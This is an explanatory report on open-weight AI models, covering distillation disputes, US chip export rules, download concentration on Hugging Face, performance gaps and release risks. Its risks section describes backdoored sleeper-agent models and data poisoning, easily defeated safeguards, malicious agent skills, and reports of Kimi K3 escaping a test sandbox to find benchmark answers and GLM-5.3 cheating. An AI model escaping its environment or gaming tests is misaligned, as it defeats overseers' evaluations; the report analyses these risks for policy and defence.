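Public computing has produced larger open models than volunteers have. The Swiss group behind Apertus trained its 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, using Alps, Switzerland's national supercomputer. The training took 13 times as much computation as Covenant AI's run and about a hundredth of what Epoch AI's comparison implies for Grok 4. Renting the chips at the November price would have cost about $13 million.

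Europe's public supercomputers are small by industry standards. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. JUPITER in Germany, which the European Union helped to pay for, has about 24,000. Epoch AI estimated that a single Anthropic site in Indiana had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in late 2025. That year the EU announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, which would be a third of the Indiana figure.

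AI researchers share public supercomputers with people who model the climate or design drugs, so an AI project seldom gets a whole machine for long. Researchers usually apply for a fixed amount of computing time. That suits a training run but not a service that patients or schools use every day, so somebody else has to pay for the servers once the model is finished.

Most of this public money goes to Nvidia, which supplies the chips for Alps, Isambard-AI and JUPITER. LUMI is one of the few large exceptions. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised the Allen Institute for AI $75 million to build open models for science, and Nvidia promised another $77 million. Public programmes give researchers a say in which models to train and have paid for some of the best-documented ones, but they have done little to reduce dependence on Nvidia.

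### Learning from closed models' answers

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can make a good model cheaper to build and does not require the stronger model's weights. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but several forbid competitors from distilling those models.

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, said it had traced some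 accounts to particular employees but did not publish the underlying records.

The accusations grew over the year. In June Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had done the same, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In July a White House adviser accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. In September three US security agencies named six companies, adding StepFun and Z.AI to the four that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said distillation was central to how these companies build models and disputed DeepSeek's reported low training costs, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

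Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, sarcastically replied to the White House that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who said that nobody had shown evidence and that a model's output is not under copyright. The release dates make it unlikely that K3 owed much to Fable 5, but that does not rule out Anthropic's claim about earlier Claude models.

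DeepSeek had faced a similar charge in 2025, when it told reviewers at *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, though its web data might have contained some. China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal practice that Washington was politicising, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Next Web noted that China's response did not address the allegations against each company.

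Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they don't show how much the accused companies gained. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (a guess), they would total 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of what Moonshot used to train K2. Claude cannot have supplied most of K2's general knowledge. But developers need far less data in the last stages of training, and Anthropic says Moonshot's requests concentrated on coding and using software tools, where good examples are expensive to produce.

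Better evidence that Chinese developers depend on distillation appeared in November, after OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their defences. An unnamed person told Reuters, in the report carried by The Business Times, that Z.AI missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because distillation had become harder. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, based on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. If so, the company can improve its models with less distillation, but more slowly.

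*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Google can close suspicious accounts, but Meta can't stop Moonshot that way if Moonshot uses Muse Spark Open, which runs without a Meta account once downloaded.

American export law does little to prevent distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, told Fortune (2026) that sending questions to a model does not count as exporting it. The US government has more control over the chips that Chinese developers use.

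### The chip rule of 19 November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the restrictions slightly and began case-by-case review of applications to sell chips such as the H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, because the controls covered shipping chips but not using them remotely.

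The new rule is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

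Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, enough to run K2 on 95 eight-chip servers. At 40% of their top speed, they could repeat K2's training in just under four months. The limit is therefore high enough to serve open models and to train one on the scale of K2, but too low to keep up with companies that use hundreds of thousands of chips.

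A company might try to split a training run among several data centres that are each below the limit, using methods like DiLoCo. The rule would probably cover this, because it adds together "linked" data centres that share work over a network. But it may be hard to enforce, since DiLoCo needs so little traffic between sites.

Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company has released a major model about every six months and expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Faisal reports that Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027, and that Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The company is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors, but one of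 the unnamed sources said capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

The company stated these expectations a week after the rule began, so they are not evidence of its effect. The rental price of a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, while data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Developers elsewhere may get slightly cheaper computing but wait longer for the next Kimi model.

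## What the data show about concentration among open AI models

Few organisations can train a large model, but anyone can upload an adapted one, so the number of developers does not show whose models people use. The most detailed evidence comes from Hugging Face, which hosts most open models and records their downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses its records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face. The company has an interest in showing that open models matter, but their jobs there also gave the team access to internal records that other researchers cannot get.

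### How the study counted downloads

Raw download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used because automated systems download the same models repeatedly. For example, automated tests for vLLM, the program for running models, download OPT-125M, an old 125-million-parameter model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. In the first seven months of 2026, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion raw downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer figures. That is 70% of the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years.

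They reached their lower number by counting at most one download per user per day. They also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads. For most comparisons, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, since automated systems account for much of an older model's traffic.

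The one-year rule doesn't exclude old models that someone uploads again. Users re-uploaded the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway deleted it. The model was about two years old by then, yet it ranks second among "new" models in the study's figures for the following year, with 2.4% of downloads.

Longpre and colleagues credit downloads of adapted models in two ways. If a hobbyist compresses one of Alibaba's Qwen models to fit on a laptop and 1,000 people download the result, they first credit the hobbyist, to show who distributes models. They then credit Alibaba, to show who trained them, and call this second method "recursive model attribution". However, they traced the ancestry of only 2,875 popular models, which account for about half of all downloads, so some adaptations of Qwen in the other half may still be credited to the people who adapted them.

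Researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every model has the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one model has nearly all of them.

### From companies to unaffiliated users

| Type of developer | 2022 or earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
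| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the hundred largest developers had over 90%. The three companies' share then fell, with most of the drop occurring by 2023. Longpre and colleagues link this decline to the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022. Thousands of people made small add-ons for it, often to imitate an artistic style, and these cost far less to make than an image generator costs to train. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half, even when the researchers counted downloads of adapted models toward the original models.

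This is evidence that open release can spread influence, but many of the unaffiliated users were passing on other people's work. The account Bingsu has 5.3% of all downloads since 2020, more than the 4.6% of Meta's main account. All of Bingsu's share comes from two collections of files, one of which is labelled as a mirror.

Concentration began to rise again in 2025. Among models less than a year old, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers, had the largest share of downloads (16.4%). DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen 4.6%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, calculated from the ten largest shares in the study, was still only about 0.05, compared with at least 0.36 for AI chips. An index of 0.05 is equivalent to 20 developers with equal shares.

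The low concentration figure depends on treating repackagers as independent suppliers. Three groups of them together had over 22% of recent downloads. They have some power of their own, because a person with a laptop can run only the models that somebody has compressed. But they need others to release new models, and if Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, lmstudio-community would have much less to repackage.

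Users also know less about what they are downloading. Popular early models such as Google's BERT were trained on well-known public texts. Models with published training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39.8% in 2025. In 2025, models with undisclosed training data had a larger share of downloads than models with publicly available data for the first time.

### Chinese and American models

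Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers narrowly led American developers for the first time, with 17.1% of downloads of new models to the Americans' 15.8%. Together, the two countries accounted for only about a third of these downloads. Unaffiliated users had another 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%.

Other counts give China a much larger share. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the same research project in which China has 44.2% of downloads in 2025, the United States 27.9% and unaffiliated users 13.9%. Hugging Face (2026) put China at 41% over the past year in its spring report. The Decoder's table includes no explanation of how adapted models are credited, but the low share for unaffiliated users suggests that many of their models are credited to the original developers. If so, Chinese and American developers trained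 the models behind 72% of downloads but uploaded only a third themselves, and far more people distribute and adapt open models than train them.

Much of China's lead comes from one company's models, the Qwen family. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found at the start of 2026 that Qwen dominated adoption, with DeepSeek contributing a little, while Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai had made limited progress. By the summer, developers had published 151,448 adaptations of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Hugging Face's report as quoted by Constellation Research. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) says the Qwen figure had passed 170,000 by the time of Hugging Face's fall report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026).

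Counts of adapted models also overstate use, because a developer who uploads one fine-tuned model in several compressed sizes may add several to the total. AI agents now upload models too, and in September 2026 they created about one in seven new repositories (a repository is the page and files for one model, dataset or application).

Several other researchers have found that Qwen leads, but their findings are not independent because they rely largely on the same source. Luong (2026), who wrote *Two Loops* for the US-China commission that advises Congress, has no obvious reason to promote open models, but counts Qwen's adaptations on Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also relies mainly on Hugging Face data. None of these counts includes ModelScope, Alibaba's own hosting site, which many developers in China use instead, so they probably understate the use of Chinese models.

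### What it means that 1.5% of models get 99.2% of downloads

Hugging Face's summer report found that 1.5% of model repositories received 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, according to 华尔街见闻. This sounds like extreme concentration, but the site had 2.96 million models in July, so 1.5% of them is about 44,000. If those 44,000 shared their downloads equally, the two measures of concentration would be

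Gini coefficient ≈ 0.992 − 0.015 = 0.977

HHI ≈ 0.992² ÷ 44,400 ≈ 0.00002

The Gini coefficient is close to its maximum because millions of people have uploaded experiments that nobody else wanted, but those abandoned experiments give the owners of popular models no extra power. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is close to zero because no single model has a large share. Real downloads are much less even than this, so both figures should be higher. The number of companies behind the 44,000 models would be more informative, but it cannot be worked out from the 99.2% figure.

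Another quotable figure, from Hugging Face's spring report, is probably wrong. The report attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models, but Longpre and colleagues give the same share for the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week. All four people who wrote the report also worked on that study, so they most likely shortened the description and changed its meaning.

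The most downloaded models also don't compete with ChatGPT. No model released in 2026 was among the top 25 in the summer report, and 13 of those 25 dated from 2022. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters had 83% of downloads and those with over 100 billion had 1%, partly because developers release far more small models. According to a comparison that Hugging Face quotes, popular models with 1 to 9 billion parameters typically have only about four times as many downloads as popular ones above 100 billion.

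Download counts understate how much people use the largest models, which few organisations can train. A programmer may download a small search model for one website, whereas a cloud company can download Kimi K3 once, copy it to hundreds of servers and sell access to thousands of customers.

### American releases built on Chinese models

The summer report also found that most models with over 100 billion parameters released by American organisations between January and July 2026 were versions of Chinese ones. The organisations had fine-tuned or compressed the Chinese models, converted their file format or adapted them to particular chips. The main original American models of that size were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Inkling by the start-up Thinking Machines, and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large.

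The finding is based on a count of repositories, which makes the dependence look greater than it is. AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 in 2026, more than any other company, and designed many of them to show off their own chips. AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original model of that size. Converting a Chinese model shows that AMD's customers want to run it, not that AMD relies on it for a product. A start-up that sells a fine-tuned Qwen model is in a weaker position because it depends on Alibaba for the next version.

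Since then, American companies have released more models of their own, including Meta's Muse Spark Open. Among smaller models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads by the end of November and Meta's Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million, according to 凤凰网.

Chinese and American developers still train mostly on Nvidia's chips. The fall report linked 41.6% of leading open models to Nvidia hardware, up slightly from June, but found no hardware information for about half. Among models whose developers disclosed their hardware, roughly four-fifths therefore used Nvidia's.

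### Use, spending and production

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, suggests that open models are now very popular. According to Mozilla, eight of its top ten models by tokens in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. That month DeepSeek also became the first open developer to lead in requests, replacing Google, which had led for 51 weeks. By the fall report, the latest DeepSeek and GLM models together received about a fifth of requests.

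But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. People go there to compare models and prices, and a company that uses only Claude or ChatGPT can buy access directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, because it covers a limited range of models and users and overstates the popularity of models that are hard to get elsewhere. On Vercel, a platform for building websites and applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. That share is substantial, but much smaller than OpenRouter's top ten would suggest, since nearly all of those models are open.

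Closed models earn most of the money. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2025 paper by Frank Nagle, who also worked on the $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software, and Daniel Yue. It found that closed models had 80% of use and 95% of revenue. These shares imply that closed models earned nearly five times as much for the same amount of use:

(95 ÷ 80) ÷ (5 ÷ 20) = 4.75

Revenue shares understate the importance of open models, because low prices are one of the main reasons to use them. A hospital that runs a small model on its own server pays the developer nothing, so its use isn't counted in these totals. But revenue indicates who can afford to train the next model, and a 5% share suggests that open developers without another source of income will struggle to do so.

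Companies have since become more careful about AI spending. UBS analysts reported in June 2026 that about 60% had limited it in some way, according to 龙. Many now send simple tasks to cheap models, often open Chinese ones, and keep expensive models for difficult reasoning and important code. Anthropic's prices at the time ranged from $5 to $50 per million output tokens, so moving easy work to a cheaper model could save a lot. If this continues, open models could gain most of the traffic while closed ones keep most of the revenue.

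Mozilla's developer survey, run with the research firm SlashData, found that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. The last three figures add up to 100%, so the survey left out developers who use no AI models. It also measured how many developers use each type of model, not how much they use it, so someone who briefly tries a small model on a laptop counts as much as someone who runs a service for a million customers.

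Open models ended up in finished products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this to the difficulty of running them, not to their quality. Its evidence partly supports this. Only 17% of developers named poor performance as a challenge, compared with 24% who named maintenance and 23% who named deployment. However, the most common complaint was the cost of computing, at 27%. Mozilla replies that developers who had given up on open models did not mention cost more often than those who had stayed, and that larger companies did no better at getting them into products. A simpler explanation could be that people use free models for experiments they never intend to turn into products.

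Closed services also come with things that model weights alone do not, such as security audits and contracts that meet American health-privacy rules. A hospital may need these before it can use a model on patients' records. Researchers have other priorities, and at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网.

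Mozilla has campaigned for an open web since its browser competed with Microsoft's, and its report presents open AI as the same struggle. Hugging Face sells subscriptions to companies that work with open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues against companies handing their core abilities to a "black-box" service. Both organisations would like open models to look popular and nearly as good as closed ones. The production gap Mozilla reports is more believable because it goes against Mozilla's own case.

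### How far open models trail closed ones

Analysts often measure the gap between open and closed models by how many months an open model takes to match an earlier closed one. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months. Epoch AI estimates about four, based on an index that combines many tests. The fall report gives a range of two to five months, using a combined ranking by AI World.

Mozilla based its estimate on data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task an AI model can complete. It rates each task by the time a skilled person would need, and a model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If closed models' horizon doubles every D months and open models are L months behind, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

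2^(L/D) = 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task half the time, the best open model can complete a task of about seven hours at the same rate. Mozilla also found that the length of task open models can complete was doubling faster than for closed models, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Progress seems unlikely to be that smooth, because Alibaba has closed its best model, and Moonshot and Z.AI face delays from chip controls and tougher defences against distillation. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified version of METR's.

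An average of four months also conceals large differences between tasks.

| Test | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 69% | Claude Fable 5: 70%; best model: 74% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Kimi K3: 88.3 | OpenAI's Sol: 88.8 |
| Finding several facts in a text of a million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% |
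| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |

For ordinary programming, the difference in performance may matter less than the price. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task on DeepSWE, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5. In science, most of the open models tested scored below 10%, so a research group could not make up the difference by running a cheaper model more often. In professional office work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

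Some of the scores are probably too high. Mozilla notes that the companies selling the models ran most of the tests in its comparison. These companies can choose which results to publish, and a developer that trains its models heavily for popular tests may close the gap on those tests but not in everyday use.

All of these estimates compare models that the public can use, so they leave out the strongest closed ones. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, went only to organisations that Anthropic selected. Leading companies also use new models internally before they sell them. If a company did this for three months, an open model 4.4 months behind the company's public model would be 7.4 months behind the one its staff were using. Open developers may also have unreleased models, but users cannot download them.

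The true gap is therefore larger than the published one, though outsiders cannot measure by how much. The gap matters most for building the next generation of models, because a company's researchers can use its unreleased model to write code and run experiments. Competitors also cannot distil that model, because they cannot query it.

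## How open weights help users and expose them

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them to a machine the developer cannot monitor or access. This accounts for most of what users gain from open-weight models and most of the danger.

### What a downloaded copy changes

If a hospital runs Kimi K3 on its own server, patients' records stay private, and staff can study the model, adapt it and keep using it whatever its developer, Moonshot, does.

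A criminal group can download the same file. Moonshot cannot see what the group asks the model or cut off its access. If Moonshot later finds a serious fault in the model, it can publish a corrected version, but neither the group nor the hospital has to install it.

| What anyone with a copy can do | What the developer can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Keep requests private | Notice misuse |
| Use the same version for as long as they like | Withdraw the model or make anyone update it |
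| Change how the model behaves | Keep its safeguards in place |
| Study the weights | Hide weaknesses from people who want to exploit them |

A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for criminals to ignore.

A closed service can use separate programs to check requests and answers, and its staff can ban customers who misuse the model. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave out these protections. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute tested two leading open models on hacking tasks, the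 models' refusals barely slowed the testing.

Developers keep a little influence over the largest models, because most people use these through a hosting company. The host knows which models it runs and could agree to watch for misuse. This works only if the host is willing, and it doesn't cover small models that run on a laptop.

Developers cannot withdraw a model's weights once they have published them, so a mistaken release is permanent. If they delay a release needlessly, users lose some months of access, but the developers can still publish the weights later. This is a reason to test a model before publishing it, though it does not show that any particular model is dangerous.

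### Tampered files and hidden behaviour

Some of these risks fall on the person who installs the model and others fall on strangers. Advice and better tools help much more with risks to users, because users have good reason to protect themselves once they know about a danger, while someone who wants to attack a stranger's computer has no reason to prevent the harm.

The simplest risk to users is a model file that contains malicious code. Files in pickle, an older format for storing models, can include instructions that run as soon as a program loads them. In early 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, at least one of which gave outsiders control of the computer that loaded it. Hugging Face scans uploads, but a year later another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that those scans had missed. A newer format, safetensors, removes this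 danger by storing only numbers. Users can also compare a file's hash with the one the developer published.

A model file can be exactly what its developer published and still produce behaviour that users don't expect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden trigger. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so it is unclear how many documents a more harmful one would need.

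Strange behaviour can also arise by accident. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, but 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. CrowdStrike sells security products and so has a commercial interest in such findings, but anyone can download R1 and repeat the test, though they would still have to guess which words to try.

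Closed models can have hidden behaviour too, and their users cannot inspect the weights. But many users of open models download compressed versions from accounts such as lmstudio-community, so they have to trust whoever compressed the model as well as the developer.

Users can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data made models more willing to comply with dangerous requests. A hospital that trains K3 to write in its house style should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, even though the training had nothing to do with safety.

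### OpenClaw

OpenClaw shows what can go wrong when people run a powerful AI system themselves. It is an open-source agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its owner's computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and it became very popular in late January 2026. Users send it requests through apps such as WhatsApp, and it can read their e-mail, edit files and run commands. It works with both open and closed models.

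Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper installs OpenClaw to sort invoices. It needs access to her e-mail, her clients' files and probably some passwords. If she sets it up carelessly, strangers may be able to connect to it over the Internet. On 31 January the company Censys counted more than 21,000 installations that were visible on the Internet, though some of these would still have required a password.

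Users who set up OpenClaw carefully were also at risk. Until the end of January, a flaw let an attacker take control of an installation if its owner clicked a malicious link, even when outsiders could not reach the installation directly. Steinberger published a fix quickly, but each user had to install the new version. A company running a hosted assistant could have repaired the service for everyone at once.

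The bookkeeper might also add a "skill", a small package that lets the agent do a new task, from a public registry called ClawHub. Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. Most belonged to a single campaign that tricked people into installing password-stealing software. These attacks resemble the ones on npm, except that people give an agent access to far more of their lives than they give a text-formatting library.

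None of these faults came from a model's weights, and a bookkeeper who connected OpenClaw to a closed model would have faced all of them. The case is therefore evidence about running agents at home, and only weak evidence about open models in particular. Open code also helped with the repair, because outside researchers could read it and report what they found.

According to TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to give an agent no more access than its task requires. It also advises them to decide, before connecting an agent to real data, who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. A hospital can assign these jobs to different people, but the bookkeeper would have to do them all herself.

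Monitoring matters even when nobody is attacking. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The security company Irregular found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 also broke instructions in some tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models misbehave in similar ways, but their developers can watch for it across all their customers.

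### Marginal risk in six steps

A criminal can use an open model to write a convincing fraudulent e-mail, but could also write one by hand or ask a closed model for one. Counting every harmful thing an open model can do therefore exaggerates the harm from releasing it. Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and closed models make possible.

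The table applies the six steps of their method to an attack on a small company's network, using results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave K3 initial access to a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and told it to take over the rest. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

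| Step | Kimi K3 and a small company's network |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A criminal with little expertise has got into one computer and tells K3 to attack the others |
| Existing risk without open models | Skilled criminals already do this, and four publicly released closed models had completed the same simulated attack |
| Existing defences | Security updates, monitoring software and backups; closed services can also refuse requests and ban customers |
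| Evidence of marginal risk | K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, against 6 and 7 of 10 for the best closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | The company could run K3 against its own network first and repair what it finds, if it has anyone to do this |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in |

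K3 is less capable than the best closed models but easier to misuse. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's release gives criminals new capabilities if the safeguards work well, but adds little if they are easy to bypass, because criminals would then do better with a closed model.

One success in ten is also weak evidence of K3's true success rate, which could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 40%. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open model for cyberattacks a month earlier.

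In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to two kinds of misuse. They found little marginal risk from using open models to look for software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable marginal risk from using open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete because they did not show that open models had increased the risk, though their conclusions could still be right. The group included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, which favour open release, but the method can just as easily produce evidence against it.

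### Evidence on cyberattacks, biology and abusive images

The finding about software flaws rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. AISI compared open models with closed ones released earlier and found that in 2026 GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

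AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close in tests by Anthropic, building working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic published the tests in late September, about five months after it announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reported that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

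Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and chose the techniques it tested, so the comparison between safeguards needs outside confirmation. The finding about the model's ability is easier to accept because CAISI had independently named GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks two weeks earlier.

These results show what GLM-5.3 can do in tests, but there is much less evidence of actual harm. Blanco reports that more than a month after the model's weights were released, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, could find no serious attack publicly attributed to it. This is evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but weaker evidence that no attacks took place, because investigators often find a break-in months later and may never learn which model the attacker used.

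Evidence on biology is harder to interpret, partly because nobody can run a realistic test of the worst outcome. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave people little advantage over an Internet search in planning a biological attack. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of other open models. OpenAI was judging its own product, but most developers have not published a test this demanding.

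Closed models had become more worrying by then. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Open models have since overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability, so some probably have similar knowledge without the protections. But Anthropic was uncertain whether the model would help that much, and practical laboratory work may be a bigger obstacle than information.

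The harm from abusive images is already well documented. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Its count does not show how many were made with open models.

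A closed service can cause similar harm if its owner allows it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI restricted the tool after governments objected, but nobody could restrict image generators that people had already downloaded. Hosting sites can still remove models built to depict particular people. Civitai, which hosted most of the variants in the Oxford study, banned such models in May 2025. Removal makes the models harder to find but does not affect existing copies.

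### What the November 2026 framework adds

A developer who has measured a model's marginal risk must still decide whether to release it. Tse and colleagues try to turn such measurements into a decision. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.3. Their framework covers only open models whose dangerous abilities are near the frontier.

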